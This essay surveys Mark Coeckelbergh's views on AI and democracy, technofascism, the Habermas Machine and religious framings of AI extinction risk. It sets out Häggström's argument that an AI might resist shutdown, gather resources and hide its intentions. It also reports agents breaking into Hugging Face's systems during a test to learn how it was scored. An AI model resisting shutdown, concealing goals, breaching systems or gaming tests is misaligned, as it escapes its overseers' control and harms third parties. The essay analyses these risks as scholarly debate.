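Manipulation usually implies a manipulator who intends it, but a feed that ranks posts by expected clicks has no intentions. Several of Coeckelbergh's colleagues at CETEP, the Prague centre he leads, address this problem in the policy brief *Improving Existing EU Policy to Preserve Cognitive Agency* (2026). They want the law to cover "careless influence", meaning influence aimed at a goal without regard to whether it gives people reasons. This definition covers the feed, but it also seems to cover campaign jingles. The difference may be that a jingle is public, so an opponent can answer it, whereas only the user sees their own feed.

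Bias in AI threatens equality, because courts that rely on a biased system such as COMPAS do not treat citizens as equals. People whom the state routinely treats as suspects also have less reason to trust it or take part in politics.

Opaque decisions threaten accountability. If an official refuses someone a visa, the applicant can ask why, go to court, or vote against the minister. If the official only passes on a score that nobody in the office can explain, the applicant has nothing to contest and voters don't know whom to blame. Ahn notes that even well-meaning designers and civil servants can cause this. Bureaucracies were never very transparent, but a judge can at least question an official. This harm looks easier to repair than the others, since a legislature can ban agencies from using scores they can't explain.

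Coeckelbergh thinks corporate power threatens self-rule. Plato compared ruling to steering a ship, and Coeckelbergh writes that citizens want to steer technology but are at worst its rowers, who supply the data that make other people rich. In *Europa moet niet proberen om Silicon Valley te kopiëren*, an April 2026 interview with Hulstaert for the Belgian magazine Knack, he said that a few billionaires largely determine what the future looks like. He had just seen a video in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, imagined private companies selling AI through a meter, like water or electricity. Coeckelbergh replied on X that nobody should make money in this way from our shared knowledge and communication.

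He doesn't expect more ethical companies to solve the problem. Hulstaert asked him about Anthropic, which had refused to give the Pentagon full access to its technology. Coeckelbergh answered that the military had used Anthropic's technology to select targets in Venezuela and Iran, and that the company had trained its model on his books without asking him.

Carmakers changed cities around the world without a vote, so one could object that private companies have always shaped the future this way. But governments eventually regulated cars, and carmakers did not own the places where people debated how to do it.

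### Truth and epistemic agency

*Epistemic agency* is a person's control over how they form and revise their beliefs. Coeckelbergh connected it with democracy in a paper that appeared online in 2022, where he discussed recommender algorithms and deepfakes. The 2025 paper describes five risks of language models.

A model may output a falsehood, by accident or because someone is using it to deceive, and a voter who believes it without checking will make a less informed choice. If falsehoods become common enough, people may no longer be able to tell what is true. Arendt thought such people were the ideal subjects of totalitarian rule. Others may become too certain because they live in an epistemic bubble where they seldom meet a different view. They can still vote, but they have no reason to debate anyone.

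People may also stop caring about the truth. Coeckelbergh takes up an argument by Hicks, Humphries and Slater that ChatGPT is a "bullshit machine", using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as talk produced without regard for truth. If citizens also become indifferent to truth, the best demagogue wins. Finally, a model that learns from old texts, and increasingly from the output of other models, may keep repeating the truths of the past. Coeckelbergh calls this "epistemic incest". But a democracy has to notice what citizens have only just begun to want, including what they feel but have never written down.

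The charge that language models produce bullshit is overstated. Coeckelbergh writes that the models are made to be convincing without any aim of producing the truth, but also that their developers generally intend the output to be true. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, and we rely on it because the manufacturer tested it. The important question is whether AI companies reward accuracy more than pleasing the user.

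The worry about old truths is now dated, since chatbots can search the web and report this morning's news. But the web is filling up with AI output. CETEP cites a Google image search for "baby peacock" in May 2026, which returned both photographs and AI-generated pictures. Someone who didn't already know what a baby peacock looks like would have had trouble telling them apart.

CETEP also explains how feeds that companies design for engagement can weaken a person's control over belief. The feed repeats whatever held the user's attention before. The user then comes to accept claims because they are familiar, vivid or upsetting, or because they fit what he already thinks, none of which reliably indicates truth. He may become more confident without learning anything, and less willing to compromise. According to Digital Watch's *Algorithm design and platform models fuel fractured realities, as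 per JRC report*, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre also blames platforms' business models and adds that many people have stopped looking for news because they expect it to reach them.

### Did AI change votes in 2024?

If AI manipulates voters so well, the effects would probably show up in elections. People around the world braced for the effects of generative AI in 2024. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan later reviewed 78 cases of AI-generated political content from that year's elections. They found no intent to deceive in half of the cases, and judged that most of the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI.

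Experiments suggest that talking with a chatbot is more persuasive than seeing a deepfake. In a 2025 study in Nature, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a chatbot before the 2024 election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, similar chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points. In a study in Science the same year, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

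This last result supports Coeckelbergh better than anything that happened in 2024, because it shows that persuasiveness and truth can diverge. But the participants had agreed to discuss politics with a machine, while voters at home can end the conversation.

In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) think that attention should now shift to longer-term risks. They predict that AI may replace political communication between representatives and citizens, concentrate wealth and power until democracy exists only in appearance, and further weaken trustworthy sources of information. Coeckelbergh could agree with all of this. If AI changes few votes in an election, that is evidence against the fear that AI will decide who wins, but not against the fear that citizens will stop reasoning together. No election result could count against this second fear, so testing it requires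 other evidence, such as whether heavy users of AI systems change their minds less often than they used to.

### Is it fascism?

In *Technofascism* (2026), Coeckelbergh argues that features of digital technology, its governance and its political context mirror features of fascism. He told Hulstaert that states and companies watch people, social media stirs up hostility between "us" and "them", and propaganda has become more targeted and harder to see. He also said that people hand decisions over to AI, which takes on an authority that bureaucracies used to have. Political power and big technology companies have grown together, he said, and companies such as Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armed forces, add a new militarism. The 2024 book describes many of these as separate dangers to democracy, but he now treats them as parts of a single form of domination, which he calls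 technofascism.

He also sees differences between fascism and technofascism. Fascists promised to restore a glorious past, while technofascism has a myth about the future, in which AI will soon be able to do almost anything. Technofascism also doesn't need open coercion. Here he refers to Herbert Marcuse, who argued in the 1960s that consumers feel free while capitalism creates their needs. Coeckelbergh thinks AI disciplines people through pleasure and convenience, so they seem to be choosing for themselves.

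These differences are large. Mussolini's squads beat his opponents and his party abolished the other parties, while a population kept quiet by convenience sounds more like *Brave New World*. Most of the items on Coeckelbergh's list also fit regimes that weren't fascist. The Soviet Union, for example, had surveillance, propaganda, militarism and official enemies. In *Worse than Fascism*, Shekhovtsov (2026) argues that the fascist label could make people resist less effectively because they will misunderstand what they are facing. He prefers the term "techno-oligarchy" for a system that he thinks breaks with almost all modern political traditions and is potentially more dangerous than fascism.

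Another problem is that a resemblance doesn't explain anything. Kremers (2026), in *Warum Rainer Mühlhoffs KI-Faschismus-These nicht überzeugt*, makes this kind of objection to Rainer Mühlhoff's German bestseller about AI and fascism. Kremers argues that Mühlhoff cannot explain why the technology elite has moved to the right, because he lumps together cyberlibertarians, who want the state to leave the internet alone, and neoreactionaries, who want to replace democracy. Coeckelbergh's list doesn't explain this shift either.

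Coeckelbergh told Hulstaert that he uses the word deliberately as rhetoric, to wake people up. He doesn't believe technology leads automatically to any one outcome, and he says we are not yet living in a complete nightmare. The comparison is fair as a warning about what an authoritarian government could do with these tools. He cites American immigration enforcement, which relies more and more on AI with little transparency or public control. But the word doesn't accurately describe the present system, which lacks too many of fascism's defining features. Using a word for its power to alarm is also odd for a philosopher who wants citizens to persuade one another with reasons.

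### What he would do about it

Coeckelbergh wants public values to shape AI from the start of its design. A "democratic AI" might show people views they don't share, counter misinformation and help moderate debates.

He also wants stronger oversight of the large technology companies, including rules and technical standards on truth. *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* examines one such rule, a new legal duty on the companies that provide the models. CETEP would start with existing EU law. It recommends, for example, that the law treat the degradation of the information environment as a risk in itself, and that platforms face deadlines and penalties if they withhold data from researchers. Researchers who set up fake TikTok profiles found that minors could still receive highly personalised commercial content, despite the ban on targeted advertising to minors. The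 platform was formally obeying the ban because the content fell outside the legal definition of advertising.

Coeckelbergh complains that the European Commission is already weakening its rules while the companies grow more powerful. He thinks Europe should also build its own technology, good enough to be a credible alternative.

He is vaguer about ownership. According to Ahn, he raises platform cooperatives and public ownership of infrastructure as possibilities but endorses no specific model. Ahn treats this as restraint that leaves room for debate. But if the problem is that a few owners decide everyone's future, the main question is who should own the systems, and better rules for the present owners would not settle it. Still, a state that owned the platforms could use them for the surveillance that Coeckelbergh fears, which is a good reason to hesitate. He would have to say whether that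 danger is worse than leaving control with a few owners.

Expertise raises a similar difficulty. Coeckelbergh proposes that citizens should define the common good and experts should implement it, with permanent institutions in which experts and elected representatives talk to each other. He acknowledges that this needs more work. The two roles are hard to separate because implementing a goal often means deciding what it is. If citizens ask for a feed that is fair to all sides, an engineer has to make a political choice between giving every party equal space, giving each party space in proportion to its votes, and favouring whoever has the best evidence. Citizens would therefore need to see what the experts had built and be able to send it back for changes.

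He ends the 2025 paper by proposing civic education as the remedy. He thinks that people who understand the limits of language models will make better choices and have better debates about technology. He also wants journalists to look for common ground instead of feeding conflict. But *When knowing more means doing less*, a survey of young American adults, found that those who knew more about how algorithms work were more concerned about misinformation but less likely to correct it or to engage with opposing views. A survey can't establish that the knowledge made them passive, since people who are already cynical may learn more about algorithms. Still, teaching people how their feeds work may not help much if they have no power to change them.

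Coeckelbergh also argued for global governance in a 2024 paper. He now sits on a UN panel that he compares to the UN's climate panel. He regrets that his panel's mandate excludes military AI and has criticised this within the panel.

### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested whether an AI system they called the Habermas Machine could help people deliberate. Members of small groups in Britain each wrote an opinion on divisive questions about subjects such as immigration and the minimum wage. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system presented the statement with the best combined ranking, the members criticised it, and the language model revised it.

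The experiments, reported in Science, involved 5,734 people. Group members preferred the model's statement to one written by a participant acting as mediator 56 per cent of the time. They also moved closer to a shared position, and the main findings held up in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population. The 56 per cent figure is a modest lead over amateurs, and a trained mediator might have done better, but a machine can do this for thousands of groups at once.

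BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the statistics but argues that AI should support the human and relational side of democracy. This is a serious criticism on a thick conception of democracy, because group members wrote to the machine and read its replies but never spoke to each other. They could agree on a paragraph without coming to understand anyone who disagreed with them.

The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised another doubt in a letter to Science, which MINT Research summarises in *Letter in Science (2025)*. Participants may have trusted the machine because they thought it was objective, without realising that its designers had chosen how to tune it and combine the rankings. Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, reject the hope that technology will repair deliberation.

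Coeckelbergh's own reply, a 2026 online letter written with Spang and titled "A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes", is less hostile. Suppose that five people discuss whether to close a hospital ward. One of them needs dialysis there three times a week, and the other four haven't seen a doctor in years. A system that gives every ranking the same weight counts the patient's no more than anyone else's, although the patient has more at stake.

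Giving the patient more weight seems fair, but someone would have to measure the stakes, and everyone has a reason to exaggerate their own. It also conflicts with the principle that citizens count equally, which is why nobody gets extra votes for being ill. But in a conversation, the patient could tell the other four what the closure would mean and might change their minds.

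## What does he make of the claim that AI could end humanity?

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Coeckelbergh has written about such fears since *AI Ethics* (2020). He mostly asks where they come from and who gains from them, and says much less about whether they are justified.

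Coeckelbergh argues at length that talk of AI causing human extinction has religious roots. He also claims, more briefly, that such talk distracts people from the harms AI does now. Neither claim establishes that extinction is unlikely, which would take technical evidence rather than religious history. His recent work leaves open whether the predictions will come true.

### Golems, monsters and superintelligence

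An AI that could improve its own design might build a better successor, which could build an even better one. People who expect this "intelligence explosion" think it would lead to a *superintelligence*, an AI that far exceeds human beings in nearly all intellectual tasks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil looks forward to a "singularity", when humans will merge with their machines. This is a *transhumanist* hope, since transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings. The philosopher Nick Bostrom shares much of this hope but also fears that a superintelligence could destroy us.

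In *AI Ethics*, Coeckelbergh compares these ideas with much older stories. In Jewish legend, a rabbi makes a golem out of clay and loses control of it. Mary Shelley subtitled *Frankenstein* "The Modern Prometheus", after the Titan who stole fire from the gods. Coeckelbergh also traces the transhumanist wish to leave the body to Plato and Christianity. In a 2024 interview with his university's magazine, Rudolphina (*"Why AI Undermines Democracy" by Mark Coeckelbergh*), he cited Homer, whose Phaeacians have ships that steer themselves and understand the minds of men. He said people still imagine artificial servants of this kind.

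In many of these stories the creature turns on its maker. Coeckelbergh points out that people don't have to think of AI as a competitor, and that in Japan they more readily see robots as helpers. But in Bostrom's best-known example, someone tells a superintelligent AI to make as many paperclips as possible, and it turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. The AI isn't rebelling, so the example is closer to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, than to Frankenstein. Pointing out that people have always feared an uprising doesn't answer a worry about badly chosen instructions.

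### Prophets in Silicon Valley

In *Prophetic memory* (2026), Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh compare today's AI leaders with the prophets of the Hebrew Bible. Lagerkvist studies media, and Scheuer studies the Old Testament. They use "prophetic memory" to mean a biblical pattern of speech that speakers follow mostly without noticing. In this pattern, a prophet appears in a time of crisis, sees what is coming, warns of destruction and tells people how to survive it.

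Their best example is the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Jeremiah looked at the heavens and saw no light, as if God had undone the creation. Harari writes that AI might extinguish consciousness itself, "turning the universe into a realm of utter darkness". Both warnings leave room for hope, because people can still change course. Sam Altman both offers salvation and warns of doom. In 2022 he wrote that we could cure all human diseases and colonise space, and a year later he signed the statement on extinction.

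The resemblance to Jeremiah is striking, but Lagerkvist and her co-authors find prophets too easily. They searched for material that combined AI with the apocalypse, doomsday and end times, so they were bound to find apocalyptic language. Some of it comes from journalists. A Guardian writer told readers to think of *Terminator* and *The Matrix*, not Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety pioneer he was interviewing. The researchers also treat Altman's "we'll see in the coming years" as prophetic. They grant that it may sound commonplace, and people forecasting house prices talk the same way. When Harari denies that he is a prophet, they reply that Amos denied it too. If claiming to be a prophet and denying it both count as evidence, it is hard to see what would count against the theory.

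### The religious "grammar" of AI

In *Artificial Religion*, Coeckelbergh (2026) extends the argument from a few famous speakers to Western culture as a whole. He uses the word "grammar" for religious patterns of thinking, and the existential aspirations that go with them, which shape people's technology often without their noticing. The comparison is a good one because native speakers follow the grammar of their language without being able to state its rules, and an engineer who has never been to church may similarly expect technology to save or end the world. The idea resembles Coeckelbergh's account of moral status, in which language and habit shape how a robot appears before anyone judges it.

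Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion whom Lagerkvist and colleagues cite, described part of this grammar in 2010. He found four elements of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing in popular books on robotics and AI: a world divided in two, a sense of alienation, a new world that ends the division, and purified bodies for its inhabitants. The hope of uploading minds into computers fits this pattern well because it separates the mind from the flesh, treats the flesh as a prison, and includes a virtual world where nobody grows old. Human extinction fits the pattern less well because nobody reaches the new world.

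Coeckelbergh connects the religious patterns with anxiety, as the title of "Myth, Angst, and AI" (2025) indicates. He doesn't seem to think people can simply give up myths. A paper he is writing with Lagerkvist and two others is subtitled "New myths for a liveable future".

### Whose power does the prophecy serve?

According to Lagerkvist and colleagues, the AI industry "founds its power base" on prophetic memory. If superintelligence is presented as inevitable, the public can only ask how to survive it, and the people building it seem to be the ones who know. These prophets then become shepherds protecting a flock, a kind of power that Foucault called pastoral. In 2023, Elon Musk warned that AI could bring "civilization destruction" while planning a rival to Microsoft's and Google's systems. Lagerkvist and colleagues think such stories attract investment, but they give no figures, and investors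 may have invested just because they expected AI to make money.

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, warned of the Antichrist and of the dangers of regulating AI in a lecture in Nashville in September 2026, according to González (2026) in *Peter Thiel, the tech oligarch who believes in the Antichrist*. The University of Vienna lists the Spanish version of this profile under both Coeckelbergh's and González's names. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, describes Thiel's Antichrist as a regulator of technology and the climate.

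Lagerkvist and colleagues include Thiel in their list of AI prophets, but they also write that none of their subjects explicitly links himself to the biblical tradition, which Thiel obviously does. He and Yudkowsky may both be following a biblical pattern, but they want different things. Thiel wants the industry left alone and uses the apocalypse against people who want to slow AI down, while Yudkowsky warns of the end of the world in order to halt the industry's most important work. The pattern doesn't show whose interests a prophecy serves, so we have to look at what the prophet wants people to do.

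### Does a religious origin make the fear false?

Resembling a religious story doesn't make a theory false. Georges Lemaître, who first proposed that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and his theory sounds rather like Genesis, but astronomers accepted the Big Bang because of the evidence. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) similarly replies to people who dismiss AI risk as science fiction that someone in 1920 would have said the same about a moon landing in 1969.

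Coeckelbergh leaves the question open. At the end of *Prophetic memory*, he and his co-authors recall that the Bible distinguishes true prophets from false ones partly by whether their predictions come true. They conclude that "true AI prophets will be revealed only once their predictions come true", and add "Or not." This is a poor test for a prediction of extinction, since nobody would be left to apply it. It also fails for warnings that people heed. Jonah told Nineveh that it would fall, the people repented, and God spared the city, so by this test Jonah was a false prophet even though his warning worked.

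Earlier evidence about his view is thin. In 2020 he thought general AI was nowhere near, which makes the danger less urgent but doesn't show that such an AI would be safe. Rudolphina reported that he sees "no need for doom-thinking", but the article was about democracy.

The religious roots might still matter in another way, because much of the public case for worrying rests on the word of experts such as Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. If experts would fear the apocalypse whatever the evidence, their fear is weak evidence of danger. But Hinton is a bad example of this. He said in 2023 that he had suddenly changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and that he now thought they were very close to doing so. The Bible's influence long predates that change, so it can't explain why he changed his mind then.

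### The case for taking the risk seriously

Häggström, who describes himself as closer to AI safety than to AI ethics, sets out the argument without relying on anyone's authority:

1. It is possible to build a machine vastly better than a human at whatever thinking it takes to gain control of the world.
2. People could build it in the not-too-distant future.
3. Unless its makers align its goals closely with human values, it may develop very different ones and put them ahead of human welfare.

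He supports the possibility by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, and that it would be bizarre if this had produced the best possible mind. The timing was the most uncertain part in 2024, but it is less uncertain now that AI does a growing share of AI research.

The claim about goals has two parts. The first is that a very intelligent machine could have almost any final goal, since intelligence doesn't rule out a goal like making paperclips. The second is that the same means are useful for most goals. A machine can't make paperclips if people switch it off, so it has a reason to prevent this, to acquire resources, and to hide its intentions until it is strong enough.

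In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) objects that there is no reason to believe software with a predefined goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. But Häggström's argument doesn't require this, because the software could seek domination as a means to the goal it already has. Grba has a stronger objection to Bostrom, who he complains says too little about how a superintelligence would come into existence.

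Häggström admits that the claim about dangerous goals is not literally proven. His argument also gives no probability, and it leaves out what governments, companies and other AI systems would do while one machine gathered power. He does explain that a program without a body could act in the world by persuading people to act for it. His worries overlap with Coeckelbergh's here, because a public that believes whatever a chatbot tells it and depends on a few companies for its information is bad for democracy and would also be much easier for a hostile AI to manipulate.

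### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh come closest to saying so when they discuss "strong" narratives about AI as an apocalypse and "weak" ones about policy and everyday use. They write that the strong ones are "mobilized to eclipse every other alternative when the world is already on edge". This is a claim about how stories work, which they don't test by measuring attention.

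Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, list the distraction argument among three common arguments that have had plenty of media coverage but little rigorous academic treatment. The argument works only if attention to extinction reduces attention to present harms, and if present harms deserve that attention more. Whether they deserve it more depends on how likely extinction is. A government that spends a year on extinction risk has wasted the year if the chance is one in a billion, but has hardly been distracted if the chance is one in twenty. So nobody can use the distraction argument to avoid the question of whether the danger is real.

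Häggström concentrates on the other premise, that attention is a fixed pool. It may not be, because people who start to worry about one danger from AI may become interested in the others. He cites two preliminary studies from 2023. Grunewald found that several measures of attention and resources for AI ethics rose substantially in the months after that spring's warnings about extinction. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could also explain the rise, since they got people talking about AI in general. Friedrich avoided this problem by running an experiment, in which people who had first read about AI safety concerns became more supportive of work on AI ethics. Neither study is conclusive, but both are evidence against the distraction argument.

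Coeckelbergh should also be careful about who else makes this argument. Swoboda and colleagues name Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, among the critics of the existential risk narrative, along with the computer scientists Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. A technology company may have its own reasons for wanting politicians to worry less about what it is building. And when Coeckelbergh raised a similar worry about AI and the climate, he didn't conclude that people should stop working on AI ethics.

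### What the stories do to policy

The best reply on his behalf is that the two studies measured the wrong thing. People may pay more attention to bias and privacy than before and still come to see AI as a runaway creature instead of a product that particular companies own. They would then focus on controlling the machine and overlook who controls those companies.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) give this reply some support. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that many treated AI as a human-like rival, while few discussed infrastructure, politics or the power of the large technology companies. They also trace the idea into policy. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023. A California bill co-drafted by the Center for AI Safety, which had published the extinction statement,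 was meant to guard against models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

The Californian bill is an awkward example because Coeckelbergh wants stronger oversight of the large AI companies it targeted. The bill, which the governor rejected in 2024, would have created an oversight board, made safety tests mandatory and held these companies legally liable. Bareis and colleagues say that Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen helped to bring existential risk into American policymaking, but Andreessen thinks AI will save the world, and Thiel describes an apocalypse that begins with regulators. Their search for papers ended in September 2024, so it doesn't cover how the debate has responded to later AI systems.

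A narrower point about who gets to define the danger still holds. A paper on aligning a superintelligence can contain entirely correct mathematics and still rest on the unexamined assumption that a private company should build one.

### Two events in 2026

In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. They seem to have done this mainly to find out how the test was scored. Nobody had given them the break-in as a goal, so this is a small real case of the behaviour Häggström describes, in which a machine does something harmful because it helps achieve another goal. The break-in was far less serious than extinction, and it was also an ordinary present harm, done by one company's product to another company. It is therefore hard to say whether someone who studies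 it is neglecting present harms or existential risk.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in November that governments should be able to block risky training and that frontier AI companies should wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next. He also delayed training his own company's next model by at least six weeks. Amodei fits Coeckelbergh's picture of the prophet who warns of a danger while building it, but if his warning only served his power, he would be unlikely to propose a government veto over his work. Still, Amodei decided on the six weeks, and even if he is right about the danger, the people who would share it had no vote on how long to wait.
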